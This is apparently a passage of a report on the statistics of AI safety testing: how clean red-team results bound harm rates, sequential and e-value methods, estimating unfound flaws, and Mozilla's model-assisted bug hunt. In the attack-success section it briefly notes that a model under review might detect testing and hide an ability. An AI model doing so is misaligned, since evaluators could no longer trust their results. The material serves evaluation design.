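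When p is small, the number of prompts needed to multiply the odds by τ is about 2 × ln(1/τ) ÷ p. Cutting the odds to a tenth takes 458 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1 per cent, 4,602 at 0.1 per cent and 46,049 at 0.01 per cent. How far the odds must fall depends on how bad each of the two errors would be, as in the last section. Kaur gives the example of a regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. Starting from even odds, this regulator needs to cut them to a hundredth, which takes 915 prompts at 1 per cent and 92,097 at 0.01 per cent.

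Kaur also uses a simpler measure, the probability of false certification, which is the chance that a model with a given harm rate produces a clean result. Keeping it below 5 per cent takes 299 prompts at a harm rate of 1 per cent and 2,995 at 0.1 per cent. The rule of three gives almost the same numbers. Of the eight test suites Kaur examined, seven have enough prompts for the 1 per cent rate, but none has enough for 0.1 per cent, since the largest has 2,100.

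| True harm rate | Chance of a clean result, 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% |

The two measures are used to answer different questions. After 299 clean prompts, a reviewer can reject a harm rate of 1 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level, but the odds of 1 per cent against half a per cent have fallen only to about a fifth of their starting value. Those two rates are close, but even when the alternative is a model that never gives a harmful answer, 520 clean prompts multiply the odds of a 0.1 per cent harm rate by only 0.59.

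For very rare harms, larger tests do not solve the problem. Kaur calculates that if a developer can run at most 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds when the harm rate in question is below about 0.0014 per cent. Nobody has good measurements of how often models would help with the most catastrophic kinds of misuse, and Kaur does not say that any particular kind falls below this rate. If one does, developers need another kind of evidence about it.

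Clean answers cannot settle whether a model can produce a harm, but one harmful answer can if reviewers are able to reproduce it. A single harmful answer may still be reassuring about how often the harm occurs. A model with a harm rate of 1 per cent would give about five harmful answers to 520 prompts, so seeing only one is evidence for a lower rate.

### Why a high attack success rate is not enough

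A skilled attacker may find in an afternoon what a fixed list of prompts would miss. Kaur's formula covers such attacks if p is replaced by q₁, the chance that the attack succeeds against an unsafe model, and p/2 by q₀, the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. A failed attack then multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by (1 − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₀).

In Kaur's invented example, a campaign of attacks succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of their previous value. A fixed list would need about 4,400 clean prompts to reduce the odds as much at a harm rate of 0.1 per cent. A second campaign succeeds just as often against unsafe models but also against 85 per cent of acceptable ones, perhaps because it counts trivial lapses as harm. One failure of this campaign reduces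 the odds by only a third, and five independent failures are slightly weaker evidence than one failure of the first. If the two success rates were equal, a failure would provide no evidence. An attack's success rate is therefore not enough to judge how strong the evidence from a clean result is, because that depends on how well the attack separates unsafe models from acceptable ones.

Reviewers can learn q₁ by attacking a model they know has the dangerous ability and recording how often they succeed. According to Kaur, developers routinely build such models for comparison but almost never publish the success rate. Learning q₀ is harder because it requires a model known to be acceptable. Both figures can also mislead if the model under review detects that it is being tested and hides an ability that the comparison model displayed openly, in which case a clean result is weaker evidence than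 the formula suggests.

### When 500 prompts are not 500 trials

All of these calculations treat the trials as independent. This was a reasonable simplification for the reactor software, since emergencies are rare and each begins with the system freshly started. But test prompts for AI models are often reworded versions of a single template, and a model that refuses one version is likely to refuse the others.

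A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average size of a family and ρ measures how alike the results are within a family. With families of 25 and a modest correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. The rule of three then gives a bound of about 2 per cent instead of 0.6. Kaur regards this correction as a rough guide and recommends modelling the correlation directly. If the 10,000 machine-made variations in Ofcom's example came from 50 handwritten prompts, with the same correlation, they would be equivalent to fewer than 500 independent prompts.

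When an attacker adapts to the model's answers, the whole campaign counts as one trial, even if the attacker is an expert who sends 100 messages. A second trial requires a different attacker who starts afresh and shares no notes with the first. Kaur thinks developers are most likely to misuse the formula in their own favour by counting messages as trials.

Published results often lack the information needed to apply any correction. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on its model Claude 2, which gave a harmful response on 4 of 328 test prompts. The evaluators had sampled five responses to each prompt, but the report does not give the number of harmful responses among all 1,640. A reader can therefore calculate the share of prompts that produced a harmful response, but not the share of responses that were harmful, which is the rate a user would experience. None of the nine reports from leading developers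 that Kaur reviewed gave enough information to judge how much the trials depended on one another.

Even if the test prompts are perfectly independent, the results apply only to prompts of the same kind. Kaur compared two popular sets of adversarial prompts with 9,089 real requests from users. The test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real requests. The real requests were ordinary ones, so the test prompts may still be close to what attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check this against. Engineers had a simulator that produced demands on the reactor in realistic proportions, but no one can do the same for attackers, because they will choose whatever works.

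### Looking at the results before the end

So far we have assumed a test whose size is fixed in advance. Reviewers usually watch the results come in, though, and are tempted to stop when the results look good. Stopping then does no harm to someone who starts with sound odds and updates them correctly, as the last section explained, but it can invalidate a guarantee that no more than 5 per cent of unsafe systems will pass.

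A model that gives harmful answers to 1 per cent of prompts has less than a 5 per cent chance of passing a test of 299 prompts chosen in advance. If the team instead restarts the count after every harmful answer and stops at the first run of 299 clean ones, the model is certain to pass eventually, after about 1,900 prompts on average. If the team reports only the final run, the result looks the same as a pass in the first test.

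James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* describes a calculation of the error rate when researchers analyse a drug trial's accumulating data ten times. A test that would wrongly declare a useless drug effective 5 per cent of the time if used once does so nearly 20 per cent of the time, because each analysis is another opportunity for a false positive. McPherson found that a threshold of 1.07 per cent at each analysis would bring the overall rate back to 5 per cent.

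Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, simulated trials with 20 looks at the data. Methods that did not adjust for the repeated looks gave false positives in 13 to 15 per cent of cases, against a target of 2.5 per cent. One method approved a treatment as soon as the calculated probability that it worked passed 97.5 per cent, and that threshold had to rise to about 99.8 per cent to meet the target. Drug trials commonly handle this by planning the looks in advance and setting stricter limits for them. Adversarial reviews rarely follow such a schedule, but some methods allow reviewers to look at the results after every test.

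### Wald's sequential test

The oldest of these is Wald's scheme from the last section, the sequential probability ratio test. After each trial, the tester updates the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. The tester stops when the ratio is high enough or low enough.

Suppose a harm rate of 0.1 per cent is acceptable, a rate of 1 per cent is unsafe, and the tester tolerates a 5 per cent chance of each kind of error. The likelihood ratio of "unsafe" to "acceptable" starts at 1. Each clean trial multiplies it by about 0.991 (0.99/0.999), and each harmful answer multiplies it by 10 (0.01/0.001). Under Wald's limits, the tester rejects the model if the ratio reaches 19 (0.95/0.05) and accepts it if the ratio falls to 1/19 (0.05/0.95).

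If no harmful answers occur, the ratio falls below 1/19 after 326 trials, and the tester accepts the model. One harmful answer multiplies the ratio by 10, so acceptance then takes 580 clean trials. It cannot lead to rejection by itself, because rejection requires a ratio of 19. Two harmful answers are enough for rejection if no more than 183 clean trials come before the second.

A rule that accepts a model only if it gives 299 clean answers out of 299 keeps out a model with a 1 per cent harm rate as well as Wald's test does. But it also rejects an acceptable model, with a harm rate of 0.1 per cent, about a quarter of the time, because a single harmful answer is enough to fail. A fixed test that held the chance of each error to 5 per cent would need 628 prompts and would allow up to two harmful answers. Wald's test usually needs fewer because it stops as soon as the evidence is clear, and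 it accepts a model with the lower rate after 326 prompts in 72 per cent of cases.

The limits are approximate, and the test gives no definite guarantee for a model whose harm rate is between 0.1 and 1 per cent. It also assumes a constant harm rate across trials, but a red team that learns as it goes will deliberately change that rate.

### Evidence that remains valid at any stopping point

An e-process is a running measure of evidence against a hypothesis that stays valid no matter when one chooses to stop. Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026), in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, explain the idea through betting. An auditor starts with 1 unit of money and bets against the hypothesis before each trial. The bets are set up so that no strategy makes money on average if the hypothesis is true. If the auditor becomes rich, this is therefore evidence that the hypothesis is false.

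By Ville's inequality, if the hypothesis is true, the probability that the auditor's money ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For an error rate of 5 per cent, the auditor has to reach 20 units. If many auditors each stop betting once they reach 20 units, their average holding still cannot exceed 1. Those who have stopped hold at least 20 each, so they can make up no more than a twentieth of the auditors. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) presents this as an extension of Markov's inequality, which gives the same limit for a single moment chosen in advance. Ville's inequality covers every moment, so the auditor can check the result after each trial and stop at any time.

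Wald's likelihood ratio is an e-process, as *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) shows for such ratios in general. To show that a model is acceptable, the auditor bets against the hypothesis that its harm rate is 1 per cent or more. With the same two rates as before, each clean trial multiplies the auditor's money by about 1.009 and each harmful answer divides it by 10. The auditor reaches 20 units after 332 clean trials, or after 586 clean trials if there is also one harmful answer. Both figures are six more than Wald's test requires, because a threshold of 20 guarantees the error rate, while Wald's threshold of 19 only approximates it. If the testing budget runs out when the auditor has 15 units, a second team can continue from 15.

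An e-process lets the auditor check the results repeatedly and choose each prompt based on earlier answers. Its guarantee requires only that, if the hypothesis is true, each trial has at least a 1 per cent chance of harm whatever happened before it. Padding a test with near copies of a prompt breaks this condition, because a model that has refused the same trick 200 times will very probably refuse it again, even if it gives harmful answers to 1 per cent of prompts overall.

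This freedom can make a real effect harder to detect. In Sokolova and Sokolov's simulation, an e-process detected an effective treatment 72.3 per cent of the time, while a conventional method with 20 planned looks did so 86.1 per cent of the time. The e-process had the advantage when researchers monitored the data continuously. An e-process can also perform badly if the auditor bets on an effect much larger or smaller than the real one. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that the limit of 1/α is often stricter than necessary. Reviewers who commit to a maximum number of trials can use a lower limit and still stop early, but they could lose the guarantee if they go past the maximum.

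The limit rises when an auditor watches several things at once. If an auditor follows ten categories of harm and wants to raise an alarm when any one looks bad, the simplest valid method requires 200 units in that category instead of 20. Bharti and colleagues show that combining the evidence across categories can be much faster when many of them are bad. The organisation still has to decide what error rate to accept. Polson and colleagues note that Ville's inequality is valid for any limit, and that the best limit depends on the starting odds and on how serious each kind of error would be.

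### Audits that adapt to what they find

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) shows what auditors can conclude from a search that targets weak points. It defines a failure mode as a group of cases on which the system's average score falls below a set threshold. The group must make up a minimum share of all cases, which is 5 per cent in the paper's experiments.

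The auditor then tests two opposed hypotheses. The model's hypothesis is that no failure mode exists. The auditor's hypothesis is that their search method will have settled on a failure mode within a set number of cases. The auditor bets against both. If the system does badly enough on the selected cases, the auditor rejects the model's hypothesis and has found a failure mode. If the system keeps doing well on the cases the auditor finds most suspicious, the auditor rejects their own hypothesis and the system passes. At most one of the hypotheses can be true, so testing both does not increase the error rate.

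The auditor can declare a failure at any time but can declare a pass only after completing the agreed number of cases. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can allow an earlier pass, because an auditor who has found nothing so far might still find something in the remaining cases. Finding nothing early on therefore doesn't justify ending the search early, whatever statistical method the auditor uses.

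Failures can show up quickly. Suppose the threshold is 85 per cent accuracy and the auditor bets that the true accuracy for some group is 80 per cent. Each wrong answer multiplies the auditor's money by 1.33 and each right one by 0.94. If 13 of the first 20 answers are wrong, the auditor has about 28 units and can stop.

In their first experiment, Zhou and colleagues used 448 difficult science questions to test an automated auditor on a simulated system that was worse at chemistry than at biology or physics. The auditor chose up to 250 questions to check, without information about their subjects, and retrained its prediction of the system's mistakes after each result. The most successful version adjusted its bets to the observed failure rate and allowed for an initial period of learning. An auditor given the location of the weakness in advance needed only 15 to 25 cases. The second experiment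 examined a real system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing and drug use, from clinical notes. It agreed with human readers 88 per cent of the time overall, but accuracy ranged from 58 to 100 per cent across 28 categories. The auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories and detected that the system fell short of the 83 per cent threshold. Zhou and colleagues report that rigorous conclusions sometimes took as few as 20 observations.

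That figure is impressive, but it applies to finding common and fairly large failures. A pass is harder to interpret. Weaker auditors, which sampled evenly across the subjects or fixed their plan after a small preliminary sample, often passed faulty systems. The statistics were correct, since those auditors would not have found the fault, but a reader could easily take the pass as proof that the system was sound. Better auditors needed more cases before they would pass a good system, because they kept finding harder cases to check.

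Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass shows there are no failure modes if the auditor is certain to find any that exist eventually and has a large enough budget. In a real review, we don't know whether the auditor would find them. If the auditor writes the test cases instead of drawing them from real use, the conclusion applies only to the kinds of cases the auditor thinks of. The minimum share of cases a failure must affect to count as a failure mode matters most when users are hostile. A trick that works on one in a million ordinary prompts is far too rare to count, but an attacker who knows it can use it every time.

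## How can reviewers estimate the flaws they have not found?

Reviewers can use the flaws they have found to estimate what they have missed. Statisticians can extrapolate from how quickly the rate of discovery is falling, compare what independent teams found, or count the flaws that were found only once. All these methods rely on assumptions about how hard the undiscovered flaws are to find, and nobody can check those assumptions directly.

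### Extrapolating from past discoveries

Suppose a red team finds 40 flaws in its first ten days and 24 in the next ten, a fall of 40 per cent. If discoveries keep falling at that rate, the team will find about 14 in the third ten days and 100 in total. It has found 64 so far, so an estimated 36 remain.

Engineers call a curve of this kind a software reliability growth model. In the best-known version, which Goel and Okumoto published in 1979, the expected number of flaws found by time t is

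a(1 − e^(−bt)),

where a is the number that unlimited testing would find and b is the rate at which testers find each remaining flaw. In the example, a is 100 and b is about 0.05 a day. The simple curve treats all flaws as equally easy to find. It also assumes that testers work in the same way throughout and that repairs add no new flaws.

*Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (2009) describes how Goel and Okumoto also used the curve to choose a release date. Testing costs money and delays the product, but a fault usually costs much more to fix after release. The cheapest plan is to test until the number of faults found per day falls to the cost of a day's testing divided by the extra cost of fixing a fault after release. By this calculation, it is best to skip testing if testing or delay is expensive enough, and best not to use the system if late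 repairs are very expensive compared with its usefulness.

These curves have sometimes predicted well. Wood (1996), in *Software Reliability Growth Models*, compared nine of them on test data from Tandem, a computer manufacturer, and found that the simple exponential curve did best. It predicted 33 remaining defects for one release, 33 for the next two combined and 10 for a fourth. The first year of use revealed 34, 28 and 9. However, Wood had to change the data or the method for each release, so the results don't show that someone could have picked the right method in advance. The predictions were also credible only when he measured testing by the computer time it used, not by calendar days or the number of test cases. A red team that plots its discoveries against the number of prompts sent may have the same problem.

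The National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996) concluded that growth models cannot be trusted to predict accurately in all cases, and that nobody can tell beforehand which model, if any, will work. Small changes in the data can also greatly change the estimate. If the red team had found 27 flaws in its second ten days instead of 24, the estimate of remaining flaws would have been 56 instead of 36.

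Di Bucchianico, Groote and colleagues (2005), in *Statistical Certification of Software Systems*, avoid estimating the total for this reason. They restart a count of clean tests after each repair and stop testing when the count reaches a limit. If each error has a 1 in 1,000 chance of showing up in any one test, 3,061 clean tests in a row keep the chance of stopping too early below 5 per cent, however many errors there were at the start. A system with a single error would need almost as many, 2,995, because the last error is usually the one that a tester misses. The tester must still know how easily each error shows up, or at least have a reasonable prior belief about it.

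### The Dalal–Mallows rule

In 1988, the statisticians Dalal and Mallows published a stopping rule that weighs the cost of testing against the cost of the bugs left in. *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* presents its simplest form. Testers should stop as soon as

(f/c) × (e^(μt) − 1)/μ ≥ k,

where k is the number of bugs found by day t and μ is the rate at which testers find each remaining bug. One more day of testing costs f, including the cost of delay, and c is the extra cost of fixing a bug after release instead of before.

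The rule follows the same reasoning as for another round of review. By day t, testers have found a share 1 − e^(−μt) of all the bugs, so about k ÷ (e^(μt) − 1) remain. In another day, they will find μ times that number and save c on each. Under the rule, testing ends when this saving no longer exceeds f, which happens when about f/(cμ) bugs remain.

The proofreading model described earlier assumes a known average number of flaws, so the number found doesn't help reviewers estimate the number left. Dalal and Mallows instead let the average differ from one piece of software to another, so a piece in which testers have found unusually many bugs probably has unusually many left.

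*When Should One Stop Testing Software?* applies the rule to simulated data modelled on the telecommunications system in the original paper. The simulation contains 1,250 bugs, and testers have about a 2 per cent chance of finding each remaining bug on any given day. If finding a bug before release saves a fifth of the cost of a day's testing, the rule ends testing on day 82. By then, testers have found 989 bugs, and the rule gives an estimate of 261 remaining, which is exactly right. If finding a bug saves the cost of a full day's testing, testing continues for about 160 days and leaves about 50 bugs. The accuracy of the day 82 estimate is unsurprising, since the simulated data satisfy the rule's assumptions.

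The National Research Council describes a later study by Dalal and McIntosh of a telecommunications system with about 7 million lines of code, 400,000 of them new or changed. Developers updated the code every night during testing, which kept adding new faults, about 25 for every 10,000 lines. After 1,337 staff days, testers had found 870 faults, and by the model's estimate 145 remained. Each of these had about a 0.2 per cent chance of turning up in a staff day, so one more staff day would have found about 0.29 faults. By Dalal and Mallows's reasoning, the decision to stop depended on the cost of a missed fault as well as the discovery rate, and stopping then made sense only if a missed fault cost less than about 3.4 staff days.

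The original rule also requires testers to know the discovery rate, μ. Dalal and Mallows called this a crucial assumption in a later paper, *Some graphical aids for deciding when to stop testing software*. It is reasonable when the same groups repeatedly build and test similar modules. The later paper relaxes it by updating the estimate of the rate as results arrive, whether the rate is constant or changes smoothly. A mistake about the rate can greatly distort the estimate of remaining bugs. In the simulated example, if testers have found 989 bugs by day 82, about 780 remain if the true rate is 1 per cent a day, about three times the estimate at 2 per cent. A red team attacking a new kind of model has little history for estimating the rate.

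### Comparing what independent teams found

If two teams examine the same system separately, reviewers can estimate how many flaws remain without assuming how the rate of discovery changes over time. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 of these are found by both. The second team found half of the first team's flaws. If it also found half of the flaws the first team missed, its 15 flaws are half of the total, so there would be 30 flaws. The teams found 25 different flaws between them, which would leave 5 unfound.

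This method is capture–recapture, which biologists developed to count animals. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and see how many in a second catch have marks. The estimate of the total is

n₁ × n₂ ÷ m,

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two catches and m is the number of animals in both. El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich (1999), in *The Application of Subjective Estimates of Effectiveness to Controlling Software Inspections*, derive it from the assumption that whether one team finds a flaw is independent of whether the other does.

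Teams that think alike break this assumption. If each team has an 80 per cent chance of finding each of a system's 20 obvious flaws, and a 10 per cent chance of finding each of its 30 obscure ones, then on average each team finds 19 flaws and they share about 13. The formula gives a total of about 28, of which the teams have found 25. Reviewers would expect 3 unseen flaws when there are 25. The estimate is too low because both teams find the same easy flaws, and the more their findings overlap, the fewer remaining flaws the formula predicts.

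The estimate also omits every flaw in a shared blind spot, a class of flaw that neither team can find however long it works. Adding 100 such flaws to the system would leave n₁, n₂ and m unchanged. When teams divide up the work, the estimate errs in the other direction. If one team attacks a chatbot's text and the other its images, they will find few of the same flaws, and the estimate will be far too high.

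The estimate is also unstable when the overlap is small. In the first example, 12 shared flaws instead of 10 would reduce the estimate of unseen flaws from 5 to 2, while 8 would raise it to between 10 and 11. A red team has to decide whether two role-play attacks with different characters exploit one flaw or two, and such decisions could easily change the overlap by two.

Software engineers have tested capture–recapture on documents with known defects. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (1997), Briand, El Emam and colleagues used inspections by software professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. The inspectors read specifications for a cash machine (17 pages, 29 defects), a parking garage and satellite ground software. Briand and colleagues compared models that allow for some defects being harder to find, some inspectors being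 more able, or both. The estimates tended to be too low, especially with fewer than four inspectors, when no model was accurate enough to use. For the satellite documents, the known defects were those found later in development. If others were never found, the estimates for those documents were even further from the true count.

For four or more inspectors, Briand and colleagues recommend a model in which some defects are harder to find than others, and a method called the jackknife. In its simplest form, the jackknife estimates the total number of defects by taking the number found and adding (t − 1)/t times the number that only one inspector found, where t is the number of inspectors. If four inspectors find 25 defects, 8 of them found by only one inspector each, the estimate is 25 + ¾ × 8 = 31. More complicated versions exist for cases where this correction is too small.

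Engineers have also tried to correct the bias using past experience. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, agree that the unmet assumptions cause underestimates, and report that an adjustment based on experience helps. Briand and colleagues say that the experiment used a text with spelling and grammatical errors, so the result may not carry over to software. *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (2000) tried adjusting estimates by the size of the errors in earlier estimates, and found theoretical limits to this approach that the data confirmed. An organisation therefore can't assume that an estimate which was 20 per cent too low last time will be 20 per cent too low again.

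Another option is to plant known flaws and count how many the reviewers find. If a team finds 8 of 10 planted flaws and 20 real ones, it has apparently found 80 per cent of the real flaws, so about 5 remain. Briand and colleagues cite the objection that planted flaws are much easier to find than real ones. If so, the estimate of 5 is too low as well.

Inspectors may be surprisingly good at estimating how many flaws they have missed. El Emam and colleagues asked 30 professional engineers at Bosch Telecom to estimate what share of the defects in a piece of code they had found. The median error in the defect totals calculated from these estimates was zero, though individual errors could still have been large in either direction. Using the totals to decide whether to inspect again worked better than never reinspecting. But the engineers were using checklists on ordinary code, and had probably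 learned from experience how much they usually miss. Few red teams have that experience with a new AI system.

The largest comparison concerns crowdtesting, in which a company pays people online to look for bugs in its software. *Crowdtesting* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) compared eight ways of deciding when to close a task, five of which used capture–recapture, on 218 tasks with 46,434 reports from a Chinese platform. The best was a simple rule that closed a task after a fixed number of consecutive reports, usually 18 to 21, with no new bug. In the median task, testing under this rule found 91 per cent of the bugs at 49 per cent less cost.

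The estimates of total bugs were usually too low. When Wang and colleagues used the simplest capture–recapture method to stop at an estimated 80 per cent of the bugs, the median task had reached only 65 per cent. The more complex methods, which had performed best in software inspection, did worse here, perhaps because workers could join or leave at any time. All these percentages are of the bugs that the crowd eventually found, so bugs that nobody reported do not count against any of the methods.

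### Flaws that turn up only once

A single team can also estimate what it has missed by counting repeats. Suppose a red team collects 200 reports, with 12 flaws appearing once and 9 appearing twice. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next report will reveal a new flaw is

f₁/n = 12/200, or 6 per cent,

where f₁ is the number of flaws reported exactly once and n is the number of reports. To see why, imagine taking away one report at random and asking whether the other 199 already contain its flaw. They do not for 12 of the 200 reports, so 6 per cent of the time the removed report would have been new. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing.

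Chao's estimate concerns the number of unseen flaws. It is

f₁² ÷ 2f₂ = 144/18, or 8,

where f₂ is the number reported exactly twice. If all flaws were equally easy to find, about 8 would be missing. If some are harder than others, the true number is larger on average, so 8 is best read as a minimum.

*Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) gives formulas for projecting both estimates forward, which reviewers can use to judge whether further work is worthwhile. If 8 flaws remain unfound in the example, another 200 reports should reveal about 6 of them and reduce the chance that the next report describes a new flaw from 6 per cent to 1.3 per cent. An organisation can then weigh the value of finding those 6 flaws against the cost of another round.

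Ecologists use these methods to estimate how many species live in a forest after catching only some of its insects. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied them to fuzzing, a form of automated testing in which a program called a fuzzer sends huge numbers of generated inputs to the software under test. Each input corresponds to an insect, and its species might be the path it takes through the software or the kind of crash it causes. Böhme ran the popular fuzzer AFL on six open-source programs for a combined 8.2 months. The estimates had fairly low bias and became more accurate as the fuzzer generated more inputs.

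The approach gives a figure even if the fuzzer has found no vulnerability, as long as it has found ordinary paths. Suppose a fuzzer has run a million inputs and found 50 paths that were each taken by only one input. The chance that the next input will do something new is then about 0.005 per cent. The chance that it will expose a first vulnerability can be no higher, because that would also be something new. For independent inputs, the rule of three gives a tighter limit of 0.0003 per cent, because it uses only the fact that no input exposed a vulnerability. Counting paths is therefore mainly useful for learning whether the fuzzer is still reaching new behaviour. As Böhme points out, such figures cover only the vulnerabilities that the test can recognise.

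Good–Turing assumes that each input comes from the same unchanging source, but AFL keeps the inputs that reached new parts of the software and generates variations of them, so the chance of finding any particular behaviour changes as the search goes on. If part of the software lies behind an obstacle that the fuzzer has not yet passed, the estimate will barely reflect it. Once the fuzzer gets through, the rate of discovery can rise again. The bias shrank in Böhme's long AFL runs, which used vast numbers of inputs, but a red team with a few hundred reports can't rely on that.

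Human attackers adapt even more. Suppose the red team files another 200 reports on variations of a role-play trick it already knows. The share of single reports falls from 6 per cent to 3, although the team has explored nothing new. If the organisation instead records only the first report of each flaw, perhaps because it pays only for new discoveries, every flaw appears once and the estimated chance that the next report reveals a new flaw is 100 per cent. The method is useful only if reviewers keep duplicate reports and continue to search broadly.

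### A bound on users' risk

The share of single reports depends on who or what produced the reports. If a fuzzer produced them, 6 per cent is the chance that the fuzzer's next input will reveal something new, which may have little to do with what users will experience. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) therefore proposes using reports from ordinary users during a trial release. If each report is a random draw from the problems that users meet, the share of single reports estimates the chance that a user will meet a defect that nobody found in the trial.

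They call this share a conservative upper bound. Their calculation treats every defect reported once as a sign of an endless supply of unseen ones. Some of those defects are fairly common and happened to appear only once, so on average the share of single reports is somewhat higher than the true risk. They suggest testing until this bound falls below the risk the developer will accept.

But the bound holds only on average, and a developer has just one sample. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas simulated a program with 20 bugs, each accounting for 5 per cent of users' encounters.

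| Reports | Average share of single reports | Average true risk | Samples in which the share was at least the true risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.63% | 0.59% | 89% |
| 200 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 100% |

With 25 reports, the true risk exceeded the supposed upper bound in 47 per cent of samples, whereas the rule of three gives a bound that holds at least 95 per cent of the time.

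With 100 reports, the bound held in 89 per cent of samples, but it failed in nearly all the samples where testers had missed a bug. In about 89 per cent of samples, the reports included all 20 bugs, so the true risk was zero and the bound could not fail. In the rest, at least one bug was missing, so the true risk was at least 5 per cent. The bound would then have held only if at least five bugs had appeared exactly once, but on average fewer than one did.

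Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas acknowledge that the estimate is noisy and mention existing formulas for adding a margin of error. A developer who wants a limit for a particular release needs that margin. Without it, the share of single reports is a good estimate only of the average risk, which is less than the paper's title implies.

The paper also considers defects hidden behind other defects. If the software crashes at sign-in, nobody can reach the faults on the next screen. Only users who get past an undiscovered defect can encounter those behind it, so the hidden defects add nothing to the risk from the current version. This argument holds until someone repairs a known defect. If a crash stopped 30 per cent of users, repairing it would let them reach screens they could not test before. The paper's estimate applies to only one version, so developers would have to collect new reports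 after such a repair.

The data must also record how often users encounter each problem. Public bug databases don't, because most people never file a report and the databases list most defects once, no matter how many users they affect. Automatic crash reports come much closer to recording this frequency. But an AI model's harmful answers usually cause no crash, so the developer would need another way to detect them. The estimate also wouldn't apply to attackers, because they seek out rare flaws.

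### Weighing flaws by severity

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas object to counting defects because ten defects in an obscure menu put fewer users at risk than one on the sign-in screen. Their measure accounts for how many users a defect reaches but, as they acknowledge, gives a crash and a cosmetic glitch equal weight. Residual risk depends on how often a flaw causes harm and how severe that harm is.

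In the telecommunications system, another staff day of testing would have found about 0.29 faults. If every missed fault cost one staff day, further testing would have saved less than it cost, and the team should have stopped. Now suppose that one fault in 100 would cost 1,000 staff days and the rest still cost one. The average missed fault then costs about 11 staff days, so another day of testing saves about 3.2 staff days and is worth running, even though the number of remaining faults and the discovery rate are unchanged.

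One solution is a separate estimate for each level of severity. At Tandem, Wood modelled only the two most serious of four levels, partly because testers rarely reported the others. *Estimating Software Reliability Using Size-biased Modelling* (2022) instead estimates a size for each bug and ends testing when the total size of the undetected bugs falls below a threshold. An organisation could apply the same idea to expected harm if it could estimate the harm from flaws nobody has seen.

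Severe flaws are often too rare for their counts to give a useful estimate. Suppose that only one of the 12 flaws reported once in the earlier example is severe, and that no severe flaw was reported twice. Chao's formula then divides by zero, and the usual replacement, f₁(f₁ − 1) ÷ 2, estimates zero unseen severe flaws. It would give the same estimate if the team had found no severe flaws.

The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next report reveals a new severe flaw is 1 in 200. If a severe flaw does 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary one, severe flaws account for about 99 per cent of the expected harm from the next new flaw. That figure depends on a single report, and if the team had missed that flaw, the estimated risk from severe flaws would have been zero.

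## When does a falling discovery rate mislead?

The estimators in the last section use a search's past discoveries to predict its future ones. Even an accurate prediction can be a poor guide to how many flaws remain, because the discovery rate also depends on who is searching and how. When a red team stops finding flaws, it has reached saturation only for its own method, and another method might find hundreds more in the same system.

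### What Firefox's testers had missed

This happened to the web browser Firefox. Its maker, Mozilla, looks for security flaws through fuzzing and manual inspection, and pays outsiders who report them. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, the company fixed about 20 to 30 security flaws a month throughout 2025, 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April.

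Mozilla had tried using language models to check its code, but they raised too many false alarms. In February, Anthropic sent Mozilla a batch of real flaws that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had helped find. Mozilla then built its own system, which tells a model that a certain part of the code has a bug and asks for a test that demonstrates it. Once the system worked, Mozilla switched to the more capable Claude Mythos Preview.

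| Source of the flaws fixed in April 2026 | Fixes |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in the Firefox 150 release | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| The same system with other models | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other techniques | about 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, meaning that ordinary behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger them. Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* puts the 2025 average at 21.5 fixes a month, or 258 for the year, so the 271 flaws that one model contributed to one release exceeded the fixes for all of 2025. Some of the flaws were 15 or 20 years old, and one was in code that researchers inside and outside Mozilla had fuzzed extensively.

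Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* explains that fuzzing reaches some parts of the code much better than others. Elite researchers find what it misses by reasoning through the source code, but there are few of them and the work is slow. Mozilla says it has seen no bug that such a researcher could not have found. If so, human experts missed these bugs because they had no time to look everywhere. In a review of realistic length, reviewers cannot distinguish flaws their method will never find from flaws it would find only after far more time.

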